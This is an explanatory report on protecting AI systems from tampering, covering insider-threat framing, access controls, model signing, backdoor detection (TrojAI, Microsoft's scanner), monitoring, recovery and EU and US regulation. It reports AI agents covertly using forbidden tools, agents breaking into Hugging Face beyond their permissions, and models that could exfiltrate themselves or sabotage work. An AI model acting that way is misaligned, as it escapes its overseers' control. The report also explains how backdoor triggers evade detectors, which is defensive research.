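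Pistillo and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, want governments to treat AI models in sensitive work as potential insider threats. They worry about misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer or user didn't intend. In tests, models have covertly tried to use tools they weren't allowed to use. Most American rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover an AI model with the same access as a cleared official. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing a model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it afterwards and deciding in advance what behaviour would end its access.

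Much of their evidence comes from artificial tests, and they acknowledge that models may not act this way in real use. The break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence that agents can go far beyond what they are permitted to do, although OpenAI had reduced some of the usual safeguards for its test.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the one posed by human staff. A company can run a thousand copies of one model, all with the same flaw. Having a second copy approve the first one's actions may add very little protection, because the two share even more weaknesses than the 40 administrators did. In other respects an agent is easier to control than an employee. The company can reduce the agent's rights to almost nothing, or close its account in the middle of a task, without worrying about employment law.

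### Survey evidence on missing controls

Many businesses lack even the basic controls. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) summarises the company's latest annual breach report, which covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute conducted the research, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM also sells the kinds of security product that the findings favour.

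About 21% of the 602 organisations in IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reported an attack on AI models or applications. Of those, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, which include role-based permissions and a second login check. The corresponding figures in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) were 13% and 97%. Only 40% of all 602 organisations in the 2026 report said they used access controls on AI models and data, and 46% said they secured the accounts of machines and agents in their AI work.

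These figures seem to show that access controls prevent most attacks on AI. If 21% of the 602 organisations had an AI breach, that is about 126, of which only about 10 had proper controls. If 40% of the whole sample had controls, that is about 241. AI breaches would then have affected 4% of organisations with controls (10 of 241) and 32% of those without (116 of 361).

But the comparison isn't reliable. The two figures probably come from different questions, and an organisation that has just had a breach is likely to decide that its controls weren't "proper". Organisations that control access to AI may also be more careful in other ways. Since every organisation in the sample had suffered some kind of breach, the survey can't show how often access controls prevented one.

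Emerging Europe lists other weaknesses in the survey: the sample was not random, the organisations reported their own failings, and the researchers thought the sample favoured organisations with more mature security. The share of ordinary businesses with access controls on AI may therefore be lower than 40%, but this survey cannot confirm that.

The two most common causes of AI breaches were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and misconfigured cloud services (27%). This supports KPMG's view that most access risks are not specific to AI. IBM also found similar rates of incidents among organisations that used open-source AI and those that bought AI from a supplier, so a business that buys its AI still has to control its own accounts.

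It is unclear how much money the controls save. Identity and access management, which means controlling accounts and their rights, was associated with breach costs that were $225,622 lower, about 4.5% of the $4.99 million average. As Emerging Europe notes, the survey doesn't establish that the controls caused the difference.

### The cost to research

In the 2026 survey, 38% of organisations had a strict approval process for deploying AI, down from 45% the year before. Ponemon studied different organisations each year, so the fall doesn't show that any of them abandoned the practice. Still, approval takes time, and a company that wants to move quickly may be tempted to skip it.

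Approval delays matter most for short pieces of work. If a training run takes six weeks, waiting a day for approval lengthens it by about 2%. A researcher who runs ten one-hour experiments in sequence would need 20 hours instead of ten if each had to wait an hour for approval. Reviewing requests also takes staff time. If 100 researchers each start ten experiments a week and a colleague spends five minutes on each request, approval takes about 83 hours a week, or the work of two people. Each of them would be reading 500 requests a week and would probably soon stop reading them carefully.

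A developer can avoid much of this burden by requiring approval only for the largest runs, access to the weights of its best models, and anything that reaches customers. Researchers could run small experiments without approval on separate machines that hold neither customers' data nor valuable weights. This does not help researchers who need the best models' weights, for instance to study how those models represent ideas.

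Controls that are too slow can also make security worse. A researcher who has to wait two days each time she uses a dataset has a good reason to keep her own copy, which would give the company a second copy to protect. If staff share logins or use the emergency route every week, the company should probably speed up its approvals as well as enforce the rules.

### Which controls could have stopped the incidents

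The judgements below assume the public accounts of each incident are accurate, although some come from the companies involved and others are disputed. Two-person approval would have been most useful against harmful edits. Least privilege would more often have reduced the damage than prevented the incident.

| Incident | Most relevant control | Could it have stopped the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys and cloud accounts used for LLMjacking | Least privilege; keys that expire | Partly. A thief could not have switched on new AI services from an account without that right, but could still have used a working key until it expired |
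| LiteLLM compromise | Least privilege for the machines that build software | No, but the hidden component would have found fewer passwords and keys to steal |
| Use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's worker | Least privilege; review of suppliers' accounts | Possibly, if the worker's job did not require the access that the group used |
| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Narrow permissions for agents, including limits on outside connections | Probably, if the agents could not get around the limits |
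| Alleged sabotage by the ByteDance intern | Two-person approval of changes to training code | Probably, if the reviewer understood the code and the intern could not bypass the review |
| Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources, February 2025 | Two-person approval of prompt changes | Yes, if the reviewer read the line and objected; reviewers reportedly missed it |
| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025 | Two-person approval that the software enforces | Yes, if an employee acted alone; probably not if the owner wanted the change |
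| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Two-person approval of the complete prompt, including old instructions | Possibly, but a reviewer who saw only the code update might have missed the problem |
| Leaks of Meta's Llama and the Mistral model known as Miqu | Least privilege, by giving copies to fewer people | Partly. Fewer recipients would have lowered the risk, but each still had a complete copy |
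| Ding's theft of Google's trade secrets | Least privilege; periodic review | Partly. He might have had fewer files to copy, but closing his account when he resigned would have been too late |
| Distillation of Claude through fraudulent accounts | None of the controls on privileged access | No. The accounts needed only an ordinary customer's rights |

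## Detecting tampering and recovering from it

Access controls make tampering less likely but can't rule it out, so the owner of an AI system also has to be able to detect it and repair the damage. The bank needs to check that its fraud model is the file it approved, and that the model still catches 90% of frauds while wrongly stopping no more than 1% of honest payments. It needs both checks because the approved file may miss this target if criminals have changed their methods, while a tampered-with file may meet it every month.

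### Hashes and signatures

The bank can check the file by its cryptographic hash, a code that serves as a digital fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit code whether the file holds one page or a terabyte of weights. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the code. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code, and finding one by trying a trillion files a second would take about 4 × 10⁵⁷ years.

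The bank calculates the hash when it approves a model, and again each time the service loads the file. Hashing at two gigabytes a second takes a fraction of a second for a 100-megabyte fraud model and about eight minutes for a terabyte. An engineer who can replace both the weights and the recorded hash can make them match, so the bank has to keep the hash somewhere he can't change it.

A buyer needs more than a hash, because whoever altered a downloaded model may also have written the hash that appears beside it. A digital signature lets the buyer check that the hash came from the publisher. The publisher calculates the signature from the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the buyer checks it with a matching public key, which the publisher gives out. If an attacker alters the weights, the hash changes and the old signature fails. The attacker can sign the altered model with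 a different key, but this only fools a buyer who doesn't check whose key it is. PoisonGPT, the doctored model that appeared under a name one letter away from the real publisher's, could have carried a valid signature made with its uploader's own key.

### The OpenSSF standard

Google (2023) proposed protecting models with two existing tools: SLSA, a framework for recording how a piece of software was built, and Sigstore, a free signing service. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, then developed a signing program specifically for models. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the sites where people share models gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its makers had meant to train.

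Two months later the group published a standard format, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signing program hashes every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and, if the publisher wishes, the datasets. It lists the hashes and signs the whole list. The buyer's program recalculates each hash, compares it with the list and then checks the signature. An attacker can't drop a file from the list without invalidating the signature.

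A publisher can sign a model with its own keys or through Sigstore, which ties the signature to a login so the publisher doesn't have to protect a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how the buyer checks the model against the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that confirms it.

Checking a model's signature confirms only that nobody has changed the files since someone signed them. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) overstates this when it describes such a check as confirmation that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". Suppose an employee at the bank relabels three frauds as honest, the bank trains its model on the altered data, and an engineer then signs the result. The signature will stay valid for as long as the bank uses the poisoned model. An intruder who controls the signing machine can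 also produce a valid signature for any files he likes.

A provenance record can help trace tampering further back. If the bank hashes the labels every night, Sunday's and Monday's hashes will differ, and an investigator who compares the saved copies will find the three changed labels. She still has to decide whether the changes were corrections. To be useful, the record must also link each model to the exact data and code that produced it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, explains how to work towards tamper-proof records of this kind. OpenSSF plans to add details such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used, but its June 2025 format left room for them without defining them.

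There is little evidence about how widely publishers sign their models. The security company HiddenLayer says major model hubs are adopting the model-signing standard, and names NVIDIA's NGC catalogue. But HiddenLayer and NVIDIA both helped write the standard, so this is weak evidence that anyone else uses it. In 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA were still advising businesses on what to do with unsigned models, which suggests businesses often come across them.

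### Test sets and earlier versions

To find out whether a model still works properly, the owner needs a fixed set of test cases that the people who train the model can't see or change. The bank might keep 1,000 past frauds and 99,000 honest payments, and run every new version on all of them. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the result must come from the model or the settings. The cases go out of date as criminals change their methods, so the bank should keep the first set and add a second one with recent cases.

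Comparing the model's decisions with the previous version's case by case reveals more than comparing their totals. Suppose the old version caught 900 of the 1,000 test frauds and the new one catches 882. Retraining always changes some decisions. Here the new version misses 48 frauds that the old one caught and catches 30 that the old one missed. If each of these 78 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between gains and losses would have a standard deviation of √78, or about 8.8. A fall of 18 is just over two standard deviations, which is suspicious but not conclusive. But an investigator can read 48 payments in an afternoon, and she might notice that 18 of them went to the same few accounts.

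If nobody is supposed to have changed the model, the test is much stricter. The same model file should give the same payment the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so even one changed decision needs an explanation. A business that rents its model and can't hash the weights can also use this test, by sending the supplier the same questions every day, with randomness switched off where the supplier allows it, and looking for changes in the answers. A change may only mean that the supplier has updated the model, which the business can then ask about.

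### Rare triggers

These tests work well for faults that affect many requests. They are poor at finding backdoors, because a test can only reveal a backdoor if it happens to contain the trigger. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, the chance that a test of *n* requests contains none is

(1 − 1/100,000)^*n*

For 10,000 requests this is about 0.905, so the test misses the trigger entirely about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of including it at least once, the tester needs

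*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 300,000

Checking each answer for a minute would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. If the backdoor worked only one time in ten when the trigger was present, the tester would need about three million requests. These figures assume that the trigger turns up in ordinary use. An attacker can make the chance of that practically zero by picking a meaningless string that no customer would type, and then no number of ordinary requests is enough.

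The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. If fine-tuning were the trigger, a buyer who tested the model on arrival would find nothing, and would then activate the backdoor by training the model on the company's own products. Buyers should therefore repeat their tests after any fine-tuning.

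### What the TrojAI programme found

A defender can examine the model itself instead of waiting for a trigger to turn up. From 2020, the US intelligence services' research agency, IARPA, paid several teams to develop ways of doing this through a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

In each round, the teams wrote software to estimate the probability that a trained model contained a backdoor, which the programme called a trojan. NIST ran the software on models the teams had never seen. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones used language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents.

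The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast, but it became less effective as models grew, because a backdoor's traces are faint among billions of weights. Trigger inversion searches for an input that consistently makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the more successful method.

The programme scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. In most rounds, the best trigger-inversion scores were above 0.9, but the score was only 0.71 on models that classify network traffic. AUC alone does not give the detection rate, which also depends on how high a model's suspicion score must be for the detector to flag it. The report does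 give an accuracy for one detector, ODSCAN, which checks models that find objects in images. It was right about 94% of 594 models on average, compared with 61% for older methods.

About half of those 594 models had backdoors, surely a far higher share than among the models that businesses download. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 94% of these and wrongly flags 6% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag about nine of the ten with backdoors and about 600 clean ones, so a flagged model would have only a 1.5% chance of having a backdoor.

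Some false alarms come from faults that nobody planted. Models can learn bad shortcuts in training, such as associating cows with grass because most photographs of cows show a field. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans", and an attacker may be able to exploit them too. A business might want to know about such a fault, but the fault doesn't show that somebody has tampered with the model.

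Detectors also tended to become too specialised. A detector that did well in one round often did badly on models from another, and many were very sensitive to details of how a model had been trained.

### Large language models

In the 2024 round, which tested large language models, the four best teams all scored a perfect 1.00. The models were versions of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion weights, and each backdoor made the model give a particular reply. BAIT, one of the winning programs, relied on the fact that the first word of the planted reply makes the rest very likely, even when the trigger is absent. It tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

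NIST had admitted models to the round only if their backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the four winning detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was no better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and weak backdoors had hardly affected the scores in an earlier round on question-answering models. But a backdoor that works one time in ten may be enough for an attacker whose victims use the model every day.

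Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models present "an unsolved security challenge". This conclusion is fair, because the programme did not cover reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than seven billion weights, and it had little time to study triggers based on a topic or on how a conversation develops.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a backdoor scanner that needs no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). They found that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text in 510 different ways. The outputs often include pieces of the poisoned training data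 that contain the trigger.

The scanner then collects the strings that recur most often and tries each as a possible trigger. It looks for strings that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the request, that make its output more predictable, and that lead it away from its normal answer. Finally, it puts the ten most promising strings in front of ordinary questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough. The scanner can succeed with only part of the trigger, because in the smallest model a single token of the real trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

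It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat one hostile sentence, or 88%. It also detected five of six that wrote insecure code when the request mentioned a certain year. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 21%:

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested BAIT, the TrojAI winner, on their backdoored models. BAIT found 77% of those based on a newer Llama and 43% of those based on a small model derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Their own scanner found 83% and 67%, respectively. They had an interest in their scanner doing better, but the result fits TrojAI's finding that detectors do worse on models unlike those they were built for.

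The largest model in the study had 14 billion weights, and the researchers had planted almost all the backdoors themselves, using two standard methods. They expect an attacker who knew about the scanner could train a backdoor to ignore inexact triggers. Their work focused on triggers with fixed wording, and Microsoft says the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same reply. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a business that rents access to a model can't use it.

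*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a subtler backdoor, whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, would not have triggered it. This suggests that the scanner would be unlikely to find such a backdoor, because a trigger with no fixed wording leaves no repeated string to detect. The result isn't proof, since the researchers didn't run the full scanner, which prompts the model differently.

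A clean scan is therefore useful evidence that a model has none of the simpler kinds of backdoor, but it isn't enough reason for a business to give a model of unknown origin access to its customers' records.

### Watching the live system

Monitoring has an advantage over any test because an attacker must eventually use a backdoor to benefit from it. If a chatbot answers a million requests a month and one in 100,000 contains the trigger, it will receive about ten triggered requests each month. The chance of a month with none is less than one in 20,000.

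The monitoring system also has to detect that something is wrong, which is fairly easy if the model does something unusual, such as contacting an unknown address, as in ProjectDiscovery's experiment. It is much harder if the model writes a program with one subtle flaw. The bank can track the share of payments its fraud model stops for each merchant and type of account, but it may take weeks to learn which of the payments the model let through were frauds. Logs that administrators can't alter are essential here too, since an attacker who can edit them can remove the ten requests that matter.

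Owners who run their own models can also monitor the models' internal calculations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers found internal patterns that distinguished triggered requests from others almost perfectly, and suppressing some of them stopped the switch. TrojAI's evaluators got similar results with a simple classifier applied to a model's internal values. Its average AUC was 0.998 when the model had learned to give the planted reply immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later.

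However, both groups needed examples containing the trigger to build such a monitor, and a business that has no specific suspicion has no such examples. The method would be more useful after an incident, when the business has found one triggered request and wants to know whether there were others.

### Provenance before behaviour

Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that a business adopting an open-weight model check its signature to establish provenance before testing its behaviour, according to Help Net Security. In their paper, they write that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

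This order matters because test results apply only to the file tested. If the bank spends a month testing a chatbot model and an engineer then downloads it again for the live service, the results apply to the live model only if the two files have the same hash. Testing first can also be dangerous, since some model files run code as soon as a program opens them.

Provenance alone is not enough, because an honest publisher may sign a model without knowing that its training data were poisoned. F5 Labs, a security research group that studied Chinese open-weight models, points out that their makers usually don't disclose the training data. A signature on such a model lets the buyer identify who is responsible for it but gives little evidence of how it will behave.

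If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise the buyer to record its integrity as an open risk. The easiest solution is to choose a signed model that does the job equally well. Otherwise, the buyer can download the model from the publisher's own page, check the name letter by letter, and ask the publisher to confirm the hash through another channel, such as its official website. An attacker would then have to control both the download page and the other channel. The buyer should also calculate a hash on arrival and sign the files with the company's own key. This can't show whether the model was altered before it arrived, but it will reveal any later change.

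The bank could then run a backdoor scanner and limit what the model is allowed to do. An unsigned model that drafts replies for an employee to check can do far less harm than one that can open customers' accounts. Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend safeguards outside the model, such as filters on its input and output, because a business can update these much faster than anyone can retrain and redistribute the weights. The buyer should keep checking the site the model came from for changed files or reported problems.

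### Restoring the system

When the bank finds that somebody has tampered with a system, it should first cut off the access they used, so that they can't repeat the change once the bank has repaired it. This means closing the account, ending its open sessions and cancelling every key the account could have read. If a backdoored model had access to passwords, the bank has to replace those too, since restoring the weights won't make them secret again. Before deleting anything, the bank should save a copy of the altered files and the logs, which it will need to work out what happened.

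The bank then has to find the last version it can trust, which is often older than the most recent backup. If an employee changed labels in March and the bank found out in September, every model trained on those labels is suspect, and the bank has to go back to February's. If it doesn't know when the tampering started but can test for the fault, it can test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the first faulty one, and so on. This finds the first faulty version among 32 weekly versions in five tests, provided that every later version also has the fault. Microsoft recommends a central registry of each model's origin, verification status and approval history, and warns that without such records a company will struggle to identify the source of a problem.

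An old version of a fraud model may catch fewer frauds than the compromised one but still lose the bank less money. February's model might catch only 840 of September's 1,000 frauds, while the poisoned model catches 900 but misses a gang's 20 payments of £50,000 each. If the other frauds are worth about £200 each, going back to February's model would miss about 80 more of them, costing £16,000 a month, but could save most of the £1 million lost to the gang. The bank should probably switch back while it corrects the labels and trains a new model, unless it can block the gang's payments with a simple rule.

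Retraining a fraud model may take a few hours, but retraining a leading language model from scratch can take months and cost tens of millions of dollars, so its developer has a strong reason to try to repair it instead. In the later years of TrojAI, the teams also worked on repairing models. One method, called selective amnesia, trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its proper task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the proper task with a small set of clean examples.

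The programme scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success it removed by the share of the model's accuracy it preserved. For example, a repair that cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81% would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In a round on image classifiers, deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52 and reduced the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51%. More sophisticated methods did much better, but Reese and colleagues warn that a defender can't be certain that any repaired model is clean.

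Microsoft's scanner does not try to repair models. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, a business whose downloaded model fails the scan should mainly plan to discard it. This is sensible for most businesses, since they can download another model for free.

The amount of work depends heavily on what the attacker changed. The times below are rough and assume the business has kept old versions.

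| What somebody changed | Finding the last good version | Restoring the system | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes or hours, by reading the differences between saved versions | Minutes, by putting back the old text | Whether the model also receives instructions from somewhere else |
| Weights | Hours, by comparing the hashes of stored copies with the approved list | Minutes or hours, by reloading an approved copy; as long as training takes if there is none | Whether somebody altered the model before its approval |
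| Training data | Days or weeks, by comparing saved copies and going through the edit history | Hours for a small fraud model, months for a large language model, after correcting the data | Whether the search found every poisoned example |

Poisoned data are the hardest to deal with because one bad dataset may have been used to train many models. The bank has to find all of those models, including any that another department trained on a copy of the data. If it knows which account made the changes, it can reverse every edit from that account. If the examples came from the public web, there may be no edit history, and the developer may have to discard everything from the affected sites.

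Before the restored system goes live, the bank should test it against the original objective, using test cases the intruder couldn't have changed. It should also run the payments that revealed the tampering, since a model can return to 90% overall performance and still let the gang's payments through. Once the model passes, the bank should sign the tested file and record its hash for the next comparison.

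## What laws, standards and audits require

Businesses that sign their models and protect their logs usually do so by choice. Some laws require such measures, but mainly for certain sensitive uses of AI and for companies that train the largest models. Other businesses can follow voluntary standards.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that score people for loans, and general-purpose models, such as the language model behind a chatbot. Article 15, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The protection must suit the risk and, where appropriate, address poisoned data and models, inputs that fool the model, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

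This wording fits outsiders better than insiders. An outsider who poisons a lender's training data is clearly an unauthorised third party, but an employee with permission to edit the labels arguably isn't, even if he does the same damage. The requirement to address poisoning may still cover him, because it applies to a type of attack, whoever carries it out.

The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts financial fraud detection. Article 15 therefore probably doesn't apply to the bank's fraud model, although it would apply to a model that scores loan applicants.

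The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation came into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body, says the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

The amendment did not delay Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Their providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The duty is the same whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a product (European Commission, *Recital 114*). It has applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*).

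Article 55 doesn't define "adequate", but it lets providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance. Companies that sign the code for general-purpose models must protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. They must also describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code applies only to companies that sign it. A company that refuses must show in another way that it complies with the Act, so signing may be easier.

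### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the largest AI developers. These are SB 53, the RAISE Act and, in July 2026, SB 315. All three share a basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

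The laws cover "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations to train, and most of the duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. For the largest model in the 250-document poisoning study, this gives

6 × 13,000,000,000 × 260,000,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10²²

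That is about one five-thousandth of the threshold. A bank that trains its own fraud model is nowhere near it.

Laws in Illinois, California and New York require each large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that became the state's law, requires the plan to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the signed act covers both modification and transfer. California's law has the same clause, and Delaney and colleagues describe New York's text as substantially identical to California's. All three laws therefore cover tampering as well as theft and, unlike Article 15, expressly cover insiders.

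In other respects the clause is narrow, because it protects only weights. It would not cover an employee who rewrites a chatbot's system prompt, or Linwei Ding's copying of Google's chip designs. The ByteDance intern's alleged sabotage would be a borderline case, since changing the training code also changes the resulting weights.

The duty to report incidents is narrower still. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives it 15 days. Both shorten this to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Under Illinois law, accessing, copying or changing weights without authorisation counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state stole a developer's best model, the developer would have nothing to report under that clause until somebody was hurt or killed, and by then it might be impossible to connect the harm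 with the stolen copy.

California and New York also set no minimum standard for the plan, Delaney and colleagues note, so developers decide how much to promise. A developer complies if it promises little and does it, but breaks the law if it promises strong protection and falls short. Cautious legal departments therefore have a reason to keep the promises modest, although customers and journalists can read the published plan and complain if it is weak.

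Illinois requires an independent audit every year from 2028. California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Voluntary standards and the White House accord

Federal agencies must use NIST's general catalogue of security controls, but both the catalogue and the drafts that adapt it to AI are voluntary for private companies. The drafts would still help the bank check whether its list of things to protect is complete.

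ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it reviews its own work. An outside body can certify that a company meets the standard, but certification does not test any particular model and may cover only part of the company. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) therefore tell auditors to check whether the supplier's training systems, data pipelines and live service fall within the certificate's scope. The bank should ask its chatbot supplier whether its certificate covers these too.

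The Alliance, an industry body, publishes these guidelines with its own set of AI controls. Thirteen of the controls cover model security, including the integrity of the weights, according to Virtualization Review (2026). The Alliance has matched its controls to NIST's frameworks and the AI Act, so a company can use the same evidence for more than one of them.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment but no penalty. Illinois will let developers follow federal rules instead of its own if those rules are equivalent and require independent audits,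 but a voluntary promise probably wouldn't qualify.

### How an auditor tests an access control

Suppose the bank requires two people to approve any change to the fraud model's live weights. An auditor wants to know whether two people approved every change last year.

An auditor checking a bank's model changes first needs a complete list of them. Approval records include only the changes that somebody approved, so she should start with the model service's log of every weights file it loaded. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends collecting release records from several systems and checking them against each other. If the service loaded 60 new files and the bank has approvals for only 57, she knows before taking a sample that at least three have no recorded approval.

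She then picks some of the changes and checks each one:

- Did two different people approve it, and did they do so before the installation?
- Did both have the right to approve changes on that date?
- Does the hash in the approval match the hash of the file that the service loaded?
- Did the engineer's temporary right to install the file expire on time?

The size of the sample matters a great deal. If three of the 60 changes had a fault, such as an approval for a different file, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them with probability

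1 − (35 × 34 × 33) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.81

If only one of 60 changes was faulty, a sample of 25 would have a 42% chance of including it. A dishonest engineer may need to install only one doctored model, so a sample this small is poor protection. If a company makes thousands of changes and a sample of 25 contains no faults, as many as 11% of all changes could still be faulty, at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/25)).

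A program can compare dates, names and hashes for all 60 changes in seconds, so the auditor has no reason to check only a sample of them. She should use sampling for questions that need judgement, such as whether the approvers read the test results before they agreed. The Alliance advises including emergency releases in the sample, which is sensible because people in a hurry are the most likely to skip a step.

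If an administrator has deleted the one change that matters from the service's log, the remaining changes may all pass the auditor's checks. The auditor should therefore compare the log with a record that the service's administrators don't control, such as the hashes of the bank's nightly backups.

### Rules, practice and results

An auditor can collect evidence that a control exists, that people followed it, or that the AI system still works. Companies sometimes present one kind of evidence as another.

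The easiest evidence for a bank to produce is a written rule with a manager's signature and the date of its last review. This shows what the bank intends, but not whether people follow the rule. In May 2025, for example, somebody got around xAI's review process for changes to Grok's prompt.

To show that the control operated all year, the bank needs records from the whole year. If it introduced two-person approval in September, every change since then may pass the auditor's checks, but the changes from January to August had no second approver. Buyers of cloud services make this distinction when they ask for a "SOC 2 Type II" report, for which an auditor tests a supplier's controls over several months. A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on a single date.

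The auditor needs both the year's approvals and the fraud model's results on the bank's protected test cases, including those for rare types of fraud. If an employee relabelled a few frauds and the bank trained on the altered labels, two honest people could have approved every new version without knowing, even if the model no longer met its objective. Good results alone don't show that the bank followed its rules, because an engineer might have installed all 60 models without permission and made no mistakes.

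Copying the weights affects neither the approvals nor the results, so an auditor would have to check separately who read or downloaded them and whether their work required it.

### What developers should tell regulators about insiders

All three state laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models, and to send regulators summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The laws largely leave the contents of the summaries to the developer. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed what the summaries should contain, including a section on employees and contractors who might steal, alter or misuse a model.

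The proposed evidence about insiders is organised by means, motive and opportunity. For means, the developer would report how much more its internal models could help someone build a weapon or attack computers than public models could. For motive, it would describe how it vets staff, and report security violations and the number of people it had flagged as a concern.

The section on opportunity is the most useful for judging access controls. In it, the developer would estimate how many people can send requests to its most dangerous internal models, how many can train them further and how many can access the weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable. It would separately count the people who can use versions without the usual safety filters. If 400 people could access the weights at one company and 12 at another, a regulator would have good reason to ask the first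 company why.

The evidence on motive is harder to interpret. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a low number of flagged employees supports the case that a developer is safe, if its vetting is thorough. That condition matters because a company that doesn't look for suspicious behaviour will also flag very few people. A regulator could learn more from how the company looks for suspicious behaviour and what happened in the cases it found.

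The developer would have 14 days to send an update if a change in the risks undermined its earlier argument that its internal use was safe. Delaney and colleagues also want each report to include the strongest arguments against its conclusions and an explanation of any evidence left out.

One proposal is for companies to give the regulator the details of how they monitor and vet insiders in a confidential annex. An employee who plans a theft could use a description of the monitoring to avoid it, and a foreign intelligence service could use the vetting criteria to choose a recruit who would pass. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of tests in which hired hackers try to break in.

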